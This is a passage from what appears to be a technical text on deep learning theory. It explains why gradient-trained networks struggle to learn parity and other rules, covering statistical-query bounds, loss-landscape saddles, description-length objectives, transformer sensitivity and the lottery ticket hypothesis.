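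"Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning" reports an experiment in which networks were trained to compute the parity of a random subset of their input bits, with each bit included with probability 1/2. The networks had one hidden layer with 10 ReLU units per input bit, several times more than parity needs. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance.

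### The statistical-query bound

Michael Kearns proved an older result of this kind in 1998, about learners that never see individual examples. Such a learner makes a *statistical query*: it picks a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within an error τ. Gradient descent is roughly a learner of this type, because each slope is an average over examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the bound for sparse parity. A learner that finds the k relevant bits among n with T queries must satisfy

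T / τ² ≥ constant × n^k

The reason is again that one function can't correlate with many parities. At most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation above τ with a given query. The learner may receive the same answer for all the others, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With 19,600 candidates and τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100, and the learner needs about 196 queries. If τ is 1/140 or less, the bound no longer excludes success with a single query. More precise answers can therefore reduce the number of queries needed, but they require more examples. The error of an average over B examples is about 1/√B, so an error of 1/140 takes about 19,600 examples.

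The bound assumes that the inputs are uniformly random, that the relevant set could be any set of k bits, and that the errors in the answers can be as unhelpful as possible within the limit τ. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has random errors instead, and it works from individual examples, which contain more information than rough averages do. For example, Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving linear equations, can quickly find a parity from individual examples if no labels are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, therefore restricts the cleanest form of such bounds to gradient descent that follows the exact average gradient plus random noise. Applying the bounds to any other training algorithm requires a separate proof that queries can reproduce its steps.

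### Networks that learn sparse parity anyway

For 3 relevant bits among 50, n^k is 125,000, which is large but feasible. Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could learn the parity in roughly that many steps.

The experiments used 15 architectures and strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, k of which were relevant (k = 2, 3 or 4). Six architectures had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or a kth power as the activation function. Eight were single units with an activation function that goes up and down, such as a sine wave, and the last multiplied k weighted sums together. Every training step used fresh random strings, so the networks couldn't memorize a training set.

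A combination of settings counted as a success if, at the best of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs got all 8,192 test strings right within 100,000 steps. All 15 architectures met this standard for every combination of bits, loss, starting distribution and batch size that the researchers tried. The standard is lenient because 20 of the 25 runs may fail, and a success rate of 5 in 25 has a Wilson interval of 9% to 39%. But with large enough batches, training was reliable for all 15 architectures.

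The number of steps grew roughly as n^(ck), where n is the number of input bits, k is the number of relevant bits, and c depends on the architecture. If c were 1, going from 10 to 30 input bits would take 9 times as many steps with two relevant bits and 81 times as many with four. A search whose number of steps doubled with every extra bit would take about a million times as many. On longer strings, however, the step counts grew faster than n^(ck), so the result holds only for small problems.

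### What happens during the plateau

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. The gradient at the start of training shows why training can make progress before accuracy rises.

Suppose a single ReLU unit takes five bits, every weight equals 1, and the first two bits are relevant. If the loss is the negative product of the output and the label, the slope for weight i is minus the average of label × xᵢ, counting only the strings that activate the unit. If bit i is relevant, it cancels out of label × xᵢ and leaves the other relevant bit; otherwise, label × xᵢ is a product of three bits.

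The unit is on when most of the bits are +1, and a majority correlates more strongly with one bit than with a product of three. The average is 3/16 for the single bit and −1/16 for the product. Gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three a third as fast.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. For this kind of unit it shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples, or 2,500 for 3 bits among 50, ignoring constant factors. (With an odd number of relevant bits, the unit also needs a bias, because otherwise both averages are zero.)

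Training can detect the gap over many steps rather than in one. With small batches, each gradient is mostly noise, which moves a weight back and forth, so after t steps the noise has shifted the weight by a distance proportional to √t. The gap moves the relevant weights in the same direction at every step, so the shift it causes is proportional to t. If the steady movement per step is a fiftieth of the noise, the two shifts are equal after about 50², or 2,500, steps.

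The proof that this works for ReLU networks requires an even k, starting weights of equal size with random signs, and a batch of about n^k examples. Barak and colleagues have no proof for small batches or Gaussian starting weights, although exact calculations on 15-bit strings showed that many sets of Gaussian starting weights have a gap of similar size.

Why does none of this show in the accuracy? Their simplest model gives an answer that can be calculated. It divides the bits into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums. The slope for a relevant weight is proportional to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², which gives

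w = 1 / (1 − t)

where t = 1 is the time at which it would become infinite. The irrelevant weights stay at 1 on average. If each block has 100 bits, the irrelevant ones together contribute about ±10 to the block's sum, so they usually drown out the relevant bit until w reaches about 10. The table gives approximate accuracies calculated from this model.

| Time t | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
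| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

Three-quarters of the way through this run, the network performed barely better than chance, although its relevant weights had already quadrupled.

The plateau isn't universal, since wide networks with kth-power units improved steadily from the start when trained with large batches. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes long plateaus under plain stochastic gradient descent with 2 relevant bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. It proposes a different update for the hidden-layer weights to speed up learning.

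### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training succeeds by luck, with noise moving the weights around until they happen to reach the answer. Luck would also produce a long flat stretch followed by sudden success, so that pattern alone doesn't rule it out.

The timing of success suggests that training does not find the parity by random guessing. A learner that guessed at random among the 19,600 possible sets of input bits would be equally likely to succeed on every guess, so about 1% of runs would finish in a seventieth of the median time. In a million training runs, none finished near the start. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs from the same starting weights had similar loss curves even when they saw different examples, which would be surprising if success depended on lucky noise.

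Training also took less time when fewer bits were relevant. It is unclear why a random search over weights would do the same, because nothing in the starting weights favours functions of few bits. Beyond a certain width, adding hidden units stopped reducing the time to success, even in networks with up to three million of them. A random search should have kept getting faster, since more units would mean more guesses at once.

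During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grows faster when the labels are a parity than when they are random, even though accuracy is the same in both cases.

### Networks with no units to spare

Barak and colleagues also trained networks with exactly k hidden units, the minimum they give for representing the parity. With three relevant bits among 30, such a network has about a hundred adjustable numbers. These networks met the same standard of success, but only with batches of at least 16, and some runs never reached a solution. Still, their success rate of at least one run in five is considerably higher than the 3 in 64 for the Game of Life.

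A deeper network did better still. It has two squaring units followed by a third, so it can compute the parity of four bits as the parity of two parities. All ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps on strings of up to 30 bits. The hand-built tree of XOR gates described earlier also combines smaller parities, but it covers every bit of a longer string, and ordinary training didn't find it.

Why would narrow networks need larger batches? Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, offer a possible reason. They define a network's *effective width*, roughly the number of genuinely different functions among its hidden units, and study an idealized learner that leaves its first layer alone whenever all the measured slopes are zero. In the case they work out most fully, the relevant bits become detectable when

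effective width × number of fresh examples ≈ n^(k−1)

up to logarithmic factors. About k units can represent the parity, but a network that narrow needs more precise gradients to discover it, and larger batches supply them. This agrees with the experiments only in a general way. Small batches also add up to a precise average over many steps, and the theory doesn't predict the figure of 16.

### When all the bits are relevant

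Training succeeds in these cases mainly because they have fewer relevant bits (k) than full parity. With k fixed at 3, the gap in the gradient shrinks as 1/n, slowly enough for training to find it. If k grows with n, the exponent grows too, and the gap soon becomes too small to use.

| Relevant bits | Candidate sets | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 19,600 | Succeeds after a plateau |
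| Any subset of 30 | about 1.07 billion | Stays at chance |
| All 50 | 1 | Stays at chance from Gaussian weights |

The last row needs a different explanation from the row above it, because there is only one full parity. With nothing to search for, the statistical-query bound doesn't apply. As Shoshani and Shamir stress, the bound shows that every algorithm has some parity it can't learn efficiently, but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, a program that always outputs the full parity would "learn" it instantly.

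Full parity is hard because of the starting weights. Gaussian weights leave so little signal about a parity of many bits that noise in training hides it, and Abbe and colleagues found that training already failed in practice at 50 bits. Shoshani and Shamir's proof applies only to much longer strings, from about 2,000 bits upwards with starting weights of variance 1, one more hidden unit than there are bits, and 100,000 steps. The proof therefore supports this explanation for the 50-bit failures but doesn't establish it.

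### Hard to learn without bad local minima

Spurious local minima like those in the previous section might also make parity hard to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of network in which local minima can't be the whole explanation.

In a *tree tensor network*, the nodes form a tree and have no activation functions. A typical node receives two short lists of numbers, multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other, and passes on weighted sums of the products. If (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a node with eight weights can compute XOR exactly. A tree of n − 1 such nodes can therefore compute the parity of all n bits.

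Furman and colleagues prove that every *minimum-norm* local minimum in such a network is a global minimum with zero loss. Minimum-norm means that no other weights with the same outputs have a smaller sum of squares. The theorem holds for every target the network can represent, with squared error averaged over all inputs, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The minimum-norm condition is necessary, since they also construct a local minimum that violates it and is not global. Training can easily meet the condition, because gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves it and a penalty on the squared weights pushes the network towards it.

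The proof also shows how training can be slow even without a bad local minimum. Suppose the gradient is zero at minimum-norm weights that don't solve the task. Some connected group of N nodes is then using less than its full capacity, and the loss can be lowered by changing all N nodes together in a particular way, each by a small amount t. The point is therefore a saddle point. But making only some of these changes has no effect on the output, so the loss falls only in proportion to t^N. With t = 0.1, t^N is 0.01 for two nodes and 10⁻²⁰ for twenty.

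For full parity, Furman and colleagues examined the point where every weight is 1/2 and the network gives both answers equal scores on every string. To lower the loss, the top node and all n/2 bottom nodes must change together. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most

constant × r^(n/2 + 1)

They call this a saddle of order at least n/2. The power of r is 5 for 8 bits and 17 for 32 bits, so the surface around the saddle gets flatter with every pair of bits added. They suspect the true order is n − 2, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

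Such flatness can slow gradient descent enormously. Suppose the loss falls as s^p, where s is the distance from the saddle along the escape direction. The slope is then proportional to s^(p−1). At an ordinary saddle, where p = 2, starting ten times closer only adds a fixed delay. With a larger p, it multiplies the escape time by 10^(p−2), which is 1,000 for p = 5 and 10¹⁵ for p = 17. The same rule applies to the multiplying network in the table of accuracies, whose relevant weights grow at the rate w^(k−1), where k is the number of relevant bits. This fits the success on sparse parity and the failure on parities of many bits.

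A run that is stuck at chance accuracy on parity is therefore not evidence of a local minimum. However, Furman and colleagues proved their theorem only for tree tensor networks, and ReLU networks do have spurious local minima. They also haven't shown that training from random weights passes near the saddle they analysed. Even if it does, they acknowledge that flatness alone may not be enough to stall stochastic gradient descent, because its noise might move the weights away from the saddle by chance.

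## When the training loss favours a different solution

Most of the failed runs described so far end at a much higher loss than the hand-built solution's. Training can also reach weights that compute the wrong function but have a loss as low as the hand-built solution's, or lower. Training for longer doesn't fix this, and may make it worse.

### How a sample rewards the wrong rule

A simple test case is the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of n a's followed by n b's. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. To predict where the string ends, it has to count the a's.

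Suppose a random generator starts from an empty string and, at each step, adds a pair with probability 0.7 or stops with probability 0.3. The probability that the string has n pairs is then 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ. The table shows an invented sample of ten strings and compares a network that uses the exact rule with one that copies the frequencies in the sample.

| n | Strings in the sample | Probability under the exact rule | Probability under the copying network |
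|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 21% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 14.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 7.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 6 or more | 0 | 11.8% | 0% |

The usual loss for such predictions is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, so a string with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. The total loss on the ten strings is 26.1 bits under the exact rule and 21.2 bits under the copying network. The copying network has the lower loss, although it never needs to count past five and gives n = 4 zero probability. About 19% of new strings have a length that it gives zero probability, and its loss on each of them is infinite.

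The exact probabilities would give the lowest loss with unlimited data, but copying the sample's frequencies has a small advantage on any finite sample. In large samples, copying lowers the total loss over the whole sample by about 0.7 bits, on average, for each frequency the network is free to fit. In the split of errors given at the start, this is estimation error, which a better search for low loss can't remove.

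### A hand-built counter and its trained rivals

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it gives the exact probabilities for aⁿbⁿ. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries a list of numbers from one symbol to the next, and gates control what enters, stays in and leaves this memory. The hand-built network's memory holds three numbers, two of which stay at 1. The third goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, and the string ends when it returns to zero. The network was correct on every string from n = 1 to n = 1,500, and its construction works for any n.

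They then trained the same design in 3,360 configurations, varying the training set size, the seed, the starting distribution and the usual protections against overfitting. These included L1 and L2 penalties, which add to the loss the sum of the weights' absolute values or squares, and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out strings stops falling. The best trained network was trained on no string with n above 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to end strings one b too early, because its count drifted slightly at each step.

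The next table gives the lowest training loss that Lan and colleagues found at or near each network's weights. The penalties have a strength of 0.1.

| | Hand-built | Best trained | Best trained without early stopping or a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Accuracy up to n = 1,500 | 100% | 77% | 65% |

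The three networks have nearly equal cross-entropy, and the one with the lowest value is the least accurate on long strings. The penalties strongly favour the trained networks, and because the cross-entropies are so close, even a much weaker penalty would favour them.

Most of the hand-built network's penalty comes from weights of 127 and 254, which hold the gates fully open or shut. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, weights of about 17 and 34 would do nearly the same job. By a rough calculation, they would reduce the L1 figure to about 33 and the L2 figure to about 670. Both are still above the trained network's figures, so the penalties would still favour the trained network, though by much less than in the table.

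### Charging for the length of the description

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, based on the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle. It adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. They write each weight as a fraction, and simple fractions take fewer bits. For example, 2/5 takes 13 bits and 413/1000 takes 41. In the invented sample, copying the frequencies saves 4.9 bits, which is less than the 13 bits needed to store a single frequency of 2/5.

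Under this objective the order reverses. The hand-built LSTM scores about 3,920 and the best trained one about 5,880, where lower is better. Lan and colleagues also moved the hand-built weights in random directions and found no better score nearby. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any random step turns a round weight into a long fraction, which worsens the score. A hand-built network with round weights would probably pass the same test even if it computed the wrong rule.

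A more informative approach is to search for networks with a short description and check what they compute. Gradient descent can't minimize the total description length, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes, which leaves no useful slope. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used an evolutionary search instead. The search found small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and several other languages, which the researchers proved correct for inputs of any length.

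Abudy, Well and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025). They put a network that solves the task perfectly into the starting population of an evolutionary search, then let the search change its weights and wiring. If the objective is sound, the search should keep that network or find one at least as good. The table shows two of the languages, correctly nested round and square brackets and a tiny fragment of English. The percentages compare the selected network's cross-entropy with that of the true probabilities.

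| Language | Objective | Size of selected network | Training strings | Test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | No penalty | 1,757 bits | −6.1% | +12.5% |
| Brackets | L2 | 2,248 bits | −5.9% | +21.3% |
| Brackets | Description length | 327 bits | +0.4% | +2.0% |
| English | No penalty | 2,625 bits | −4.0% | +39.4% |
| English | L2 | 1,330 bits | −1.3% | +21.0% |
| English | Description length | 414 bits | 0.0% | +2.0% |

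With no penalty or an L2 penalty, the search replaced a perfect network with one that fitted the training strings better and the test strings worse. Description length did much better. Abudy and colleagues conclude that it preserves or compresses perfect solutions, but their figures don't fully support this. The 2% errors mean the search replaced a perfect network with a slightly wrong one in both languages. For brackets, the wrong network was 252 bits shorter and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. At that rate, the training set would have to be nearly 30 times as large for the perfect network to score better. An objective that rewards short descriptions can still favour a wrong rule if the sample contains too little evidence against it.

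### Solutions that small changes destroy

A correct solution can also have the lowest possible loss but occupy a tiny region of weight space, while other functions occupy much larger ones. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove this for transformers that compute the parity of long strings.

Their explanation uses *average sensitivity*, which is the number of bits in an n-bit string that would change a function's answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all strings. Flipping any bit changes parity, so its average sensitivity is n. Flipping one bit changes majority (whether most bits are 1) only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, and its average sensitivity is about 0.8√n. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. For 25 bits, the three values are 25, about 4, and 1.

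High sensitivity is awkward for a transformer because attention takes averages. If the bits are +1 and −1, flipping one bit in 100 moves their plain average by only 0.02, but parity has to turn that into a complete change of answer. A transformer can get the necessary magnification from layer normalization, which divides a list of numbers by their spread. If the spread is tiny, small differences become large. Hahn and Rofin call this magnification the blow-up and prove that

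C × average of blow-up² ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n

where s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, and C is a quantity that grows with the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. Longer strings therefore need larger weights, more blow-up, or both.

The blow-up depends on a delicate balance among the weights, and small random changes usually upset it. To measure the effect, Hahn and Rofin shift all the weights except the position codes by a small random amount and take the average squared change in the output. They call this the *sharpness*. For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, they prove that however small the shift, on long enough strings

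sharpness ≥ s/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially as the network widens)

For parity, s/n is 1. A network that always outputs 0 also has an average squared error of 1 on parity, so even the slightest shift can increase the error as much as replacing the trained network with one that always outputs 0. For majority and the first bit, s/n goes to zero as strings get longer, and the theorem predicts no such problem.

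This also makes failure on longer strings likely. A network trained on short strings may get close enough to an exact solution that its training loss is nearly zero, but the remaining error in its weights will make its answers wrong on sufficiently long strings. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens. It applies to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and it describes the loss around a solution rather than the path that training takes.

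The experiments agree with the theory at short lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. But Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't converge, so these results don't show how often training succeeds.

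In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin tested which function a transformer learns when several fit the training data. They generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Measured over all 1,024 strings, the learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. When new transformers were trained on all the strings, those trained on the learned functions also had lower sharpness than those trained on the originals. This supports the idea that training tends towards functions that occupy flatter regions.

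### Right on short inputs, wrong on long ones

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained small transformers on 19 tasks and compared the results with seven theories of what transformers can do. In one set of experiments, they trained and tested a four-layer transformer at the same input size, which ranged from 8 to 256. In another, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using 27 designs with five seeds each. They counted a task as solved if at least one run reached 90% after adjustment for guessing.

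A network can fit its training strings without learning the rule behind them, as happened with brackets nested at most four deep. A transformer can represent this task at any length, and training solved it at every size when the training strings were as long as the test strings. But no design trained only on short strings stayed above the threshold up to length 256. With one type of bracket and unlimited depth, only one of 135 runs did. On majority, which also requires the network to combine information from the whole string, networks trained on short strings did succeed on long ones.

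The parity runs failed differently, by getting stuck during training. Even with eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256, the five runs ended with training accuracies between 49.7% and 59.1%. Some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned 25-bit parity, so the outcome depends heavily on the design and training procedure. Sensitivity correctly predicted success or failure in training for six of the nine tasks to which it applies. Training failed on the other three, including binary addition, though this measure classed them as easy, so high sensitivity is not the only obstacle.

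Description length also appears in a theory of how many examples a transformer needs. The theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. These programs can be translated into transformers, and many researchers expect transformers to extend a task to longer inputs if a C-RASP program can solve it. For every k, a C-RASP program can compute parity on strings with at most k ones, but trained transformers fail to extend this task to longer inputs even at k = 50.

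In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain this by the length of the program. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that the number of examples needed to identify the right rule is at most exponential in the program's length. Checking whether a string has at least k ones takes a program whose length grows with log k, so the bound grows only polynomially with k. The length of their program for restricted parity grows with k, so the bound is exponential in k. This upper bound applies to an ideal learner that checks every short program, so it doesn't prove that training needs that many examples.

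Hand-built weights allow a more direct comparison. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain descriptions of the tasks. They proved most of these networks exact, then trained ten of the designs by gradient descent, tuning the settings and using three seeds for the final runs. One written network computes distances in a maze and is exact on both 10-by-10 and 30-by-30 mazes. Trained networks four times as wide got 98.6% to 99.7% right on the 10-by-10 mazes, but at most 0.15% of cells right on the 30-by-30 ones.

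A network trained to read Roman numerals from 1 to 999 got every number from 1,000 to 3,999 wrong with all three random seeds. In its training data, the letter M appeared only in CM, as in 900. The same design reached 96% to 97% accuracy with a random split of all the numerals, so the choice of examples mattered more than the design.

In some of these experiments, the training examples don't determine the rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a network to find the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099 and tested it on other centuries. Some of the inputs encoding the century's digits were always zero in training, so the weights from those inputs got no gradient and kept their random starting values, apart from any uniform shrinkage. Accuracy on the unseen centuries was 7% to 15%, about what guessing would give. Giving the century as a single number, which does vary in training,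 didn't help. A wrong rule and the right one can both fit the training dates perfectly, so the loss doesn't favour the wrong one.

### Telling a wrong solution from a stuck run

If someone has built a solution by hand, we can easily check which kind of failure has occurred by comparing the training loss at the hand-built weights with the loss at the end of training. Both losses must be computed on the same examples and with the same penalty.

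| Loss at the end of training | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the hand-built loss | Training got stuck | XOR with two dead units: 0.25 against 0 |
| About equal | The training data barely distinguish the solutions | LSTM counter: 0.358 against 0.358 |
| Well below the hand-built loss | The objective favours something else | LSTM counter with L2: 42 against 37,200 |

Except in the stuck case, accuracy on the training examples may be perfect, in which case the error will appear only on inputs outside the training range, such as longer ones. When the loss includes a penalty, the fair comparison is with the version of the hand-built solution that has the smallest penalty, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can change the penalty without changing the function.

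Another check is to start training at the hand-built weights, which Abudy and colleagues did with gradient descent for three of their languages. Without a penalty, the training loss fell very slightly, while the test loss rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points relative to the optimum. The direction of these changes agrees with their argument, but the changes are tiny. At the one penalty strength they tried, L1 and L2 penalties raised the test loss by up to about four points.

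Training can get stuck, as it did when Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, they report that the model got fewer than 1% of products right after ordinary training. The loss on the middle digits levelled off and did not fall again. A model with the same design got 100% right when its training examples included intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed. Weights with a much lower loss therefore exist, but ordinary training did not find them. Bai and colleagues call the stopping point a local optimum, although a flat loss curve alone isn't enough to show that.

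Both kinds of failure can affect the same task. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a description-length objective that gradient descent can minimize, and tried it on parity. They used a compiler to produce a transformer that computes parity exactly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
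|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the ordinary loss fitted every example but found the wrong function. The new objective strongly favours the compiled solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights didn't find it. A simpler network that only had to copy its input failed in a similar way. Its hand-built weights form a few tight clusters, which have a short description, but training produced one broad cluster.

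## How width, activation functions and connections change what is found

In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon found that the minimal one-step network learned the game in 4.7% of runs, while a network three times as wide learned it in more than half. Adding one or two spare units had a similar effect on Safran and Shamir's student networks. Springer and Kenyon explained the effect of width with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which comes from work on larger image-recognition networks.

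### The lottery ticket hypothesis

*Pruning* removes the least useful weights from a trained network. It can often remove 90% of them without lowering accuracy, yet the small network that is left usually learns less well if it starts again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the original starting weights make the difference. Their hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the whole network's test accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights, in at most the same number of steps. They call such a subnetwork a *winning ticket* and find it as follows:

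1. Give the network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that have ended up smallest, for example 20% of each layer.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their original starting values and train again.

After seven rounds of removing 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% of the original weights are left. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, the winning ticket at this size reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control became less accurate than the full network when about 21% of the weights remained, while the winning tickets did so only at about 3%.

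The starting weights therefore matter, since the control networks learned more slowly and did worse on new images. But with at least 5% of the weights left, they still reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, so they did not fail in the way that minimal Game of Life networks do.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They had not tested this conjecture. Springer and Kenyon rely on it to explain their own results.

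Evidence from larger networks is mixed on how much the starting weights matter. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that an image-recognition network could lose up to 80% of its weights and still match its original accuracy when retrained from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the original starting weights did matter when more weights were removed. In deep networks, resetting the weights to their values from early in training works more reliably than resetting them to their starting values, according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026). Those early values already reflect some training, so they are not purely a matter of chance.

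*Sign-In to the Lottery* tested what a pruned network needs to inherit. A standard pruning method removed 90% of the weights of a network that classifies photographs, and the result was 74.7% accurate. The researchers then kept its connections and trained it again from different starting weights:

| Starting weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned signs, random sizes | 74.9% |
| Learned sizes, random signs | 70.9% |
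| Random signs and sizes | 70.6% |

The signs supplied nearly all the benefit. But about half of them had changed by the end of the original training, so training the full network had found good signs rather than just keeping a lucky initial set.

Researchers have also looked for winning tickets without the long rounds of training. A position paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), judged that finding them before training had not become a practical method. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports a much faster search near the start of training. For a small image network with only 0.7% of its weights left, it reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, compared with 68.3% in 95.2 minutes for the older method of resetting weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that a random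 subset of weights can be enough for further training of pretrained language models by reinforcement learning. Those models start from trained weights, so this doesn't show that random subsets of an untrained network would work.

### Counting tickets in the Game of Life

Simple arithmetic gives a rough test of the conjecture. Suppose that every subnetwork of minimal size has the minimal network's 4.7% chance of success, and that a wide network succeeds if any of them does. A network with m = 3 has six filters, enough for three separate pairs. Three independent tries would succeed with probability

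1 − (1 − 0.047)³ ≈ 13%

which is far below the observed rate of more than 50%. Even at the top of the Wilson interval for the minimal network, a 13% chance per try, three tries would give only 34%.

However, any two of the six filters might work together, and six filters form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁵ ≈ 51%

This calculation is only an illustration, because each filter belongs to five pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the other four filters affect the output while a pair is training. The prediction is also very uncertain, ranging from 22% to 87% across the Wilson interval for the 4.7%. Counting the three combining units as well gives 45 possible subnetworks and a prediction of about 88%.

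The same arithmetic can be extended to longer predictions. If a subnetwork needs a good pair of filters at every step, and the chances multiply, a two-step subnetwork succeeds with probability 0.047², or 0.22%. A wider network offers many more combinations of pairs:

| Steps | Width m | Combinations of pairs | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 50% or less |
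| 1 | 3 | 15 | 51% | above 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 225 | 39% | 50% or less |
| 2 | 4 | 784 | 82% | above 50% |
| 3 | 24 | 1.4 billion | nearly 100% | 50% or less |

The predictions match the observations for one and two steps but are far off for three. The last row fits only if each three-step subnetwork has a chance of success below about one in two billion. Either the chance of success falls sharply as steps are added, perhaps because training never includes the intermediate boards, or wide networks don't succeed by containing a lucky small network.

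The lower risk that all the combining units start dead can't explain the effect of width either. A quarter of minimal networks start that way, and excluding them would raise the success rate only from 4.7% to about 6.3%. Pruning the successful wide networks back to two filters would test more directly whether one pair of filters solves the task, but Springer and Kenyon don't report doing this.

### Narrow networks that train well

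Training may not need extra width if it can stay in a region of weights where it can't get stuck. Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem about such a region came up at the start, also designed a training method that stays inside it. Their networks have one hidden layer with at least 2n/d hidden units, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with 50 inputs each, that means at least 40 hidden units.

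Half of the hidden units get random weights. The other half are copies whose output weights have the opposite sign, so the network initially outputs zero for every input. Small changes to the hidden weights can then move the outputs on the training examples in any combination of directions. Some small change makes all these outputs proportional to the correct answers, and scaling up the output weights then makes them match the answers exactly.

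Training a wide network can't get stuck near its random starting weights while any error remains. The slope for each hidden weight is the sum, over the examples, of each example's error times the rate at which its output changes with that weight. Near the start, the lists of these rates for different examples are linearly independent, so the slopes can all be zero only if every error is zero. In a narrow network, ordinary training can move the weights so far that the lists are no longer independent.

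Zhang and colleagues therefore limit how far the hidden weights can move. If a step takes them more than a distance ε from their starting values, the method moves them back to that limit. It also keeps the output weights in opposite pairs and away from zero. Under these constraints, any point with no allowed downhill direction has a loss of at most a constant times ε². Zhang and colleagues expect the method to reach such a point but haven't proved that it does.

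In experiments on artificial data, the new method reached a low loss at every width tested, from 20 to 1,200 hidden units, while ordinary training failed in narrow networks. Limiting the movement without the mirrored start failed too. On photographs, a network with 64 channels in its last block, trained with the new method, did nearly as well as the standard network with 512.

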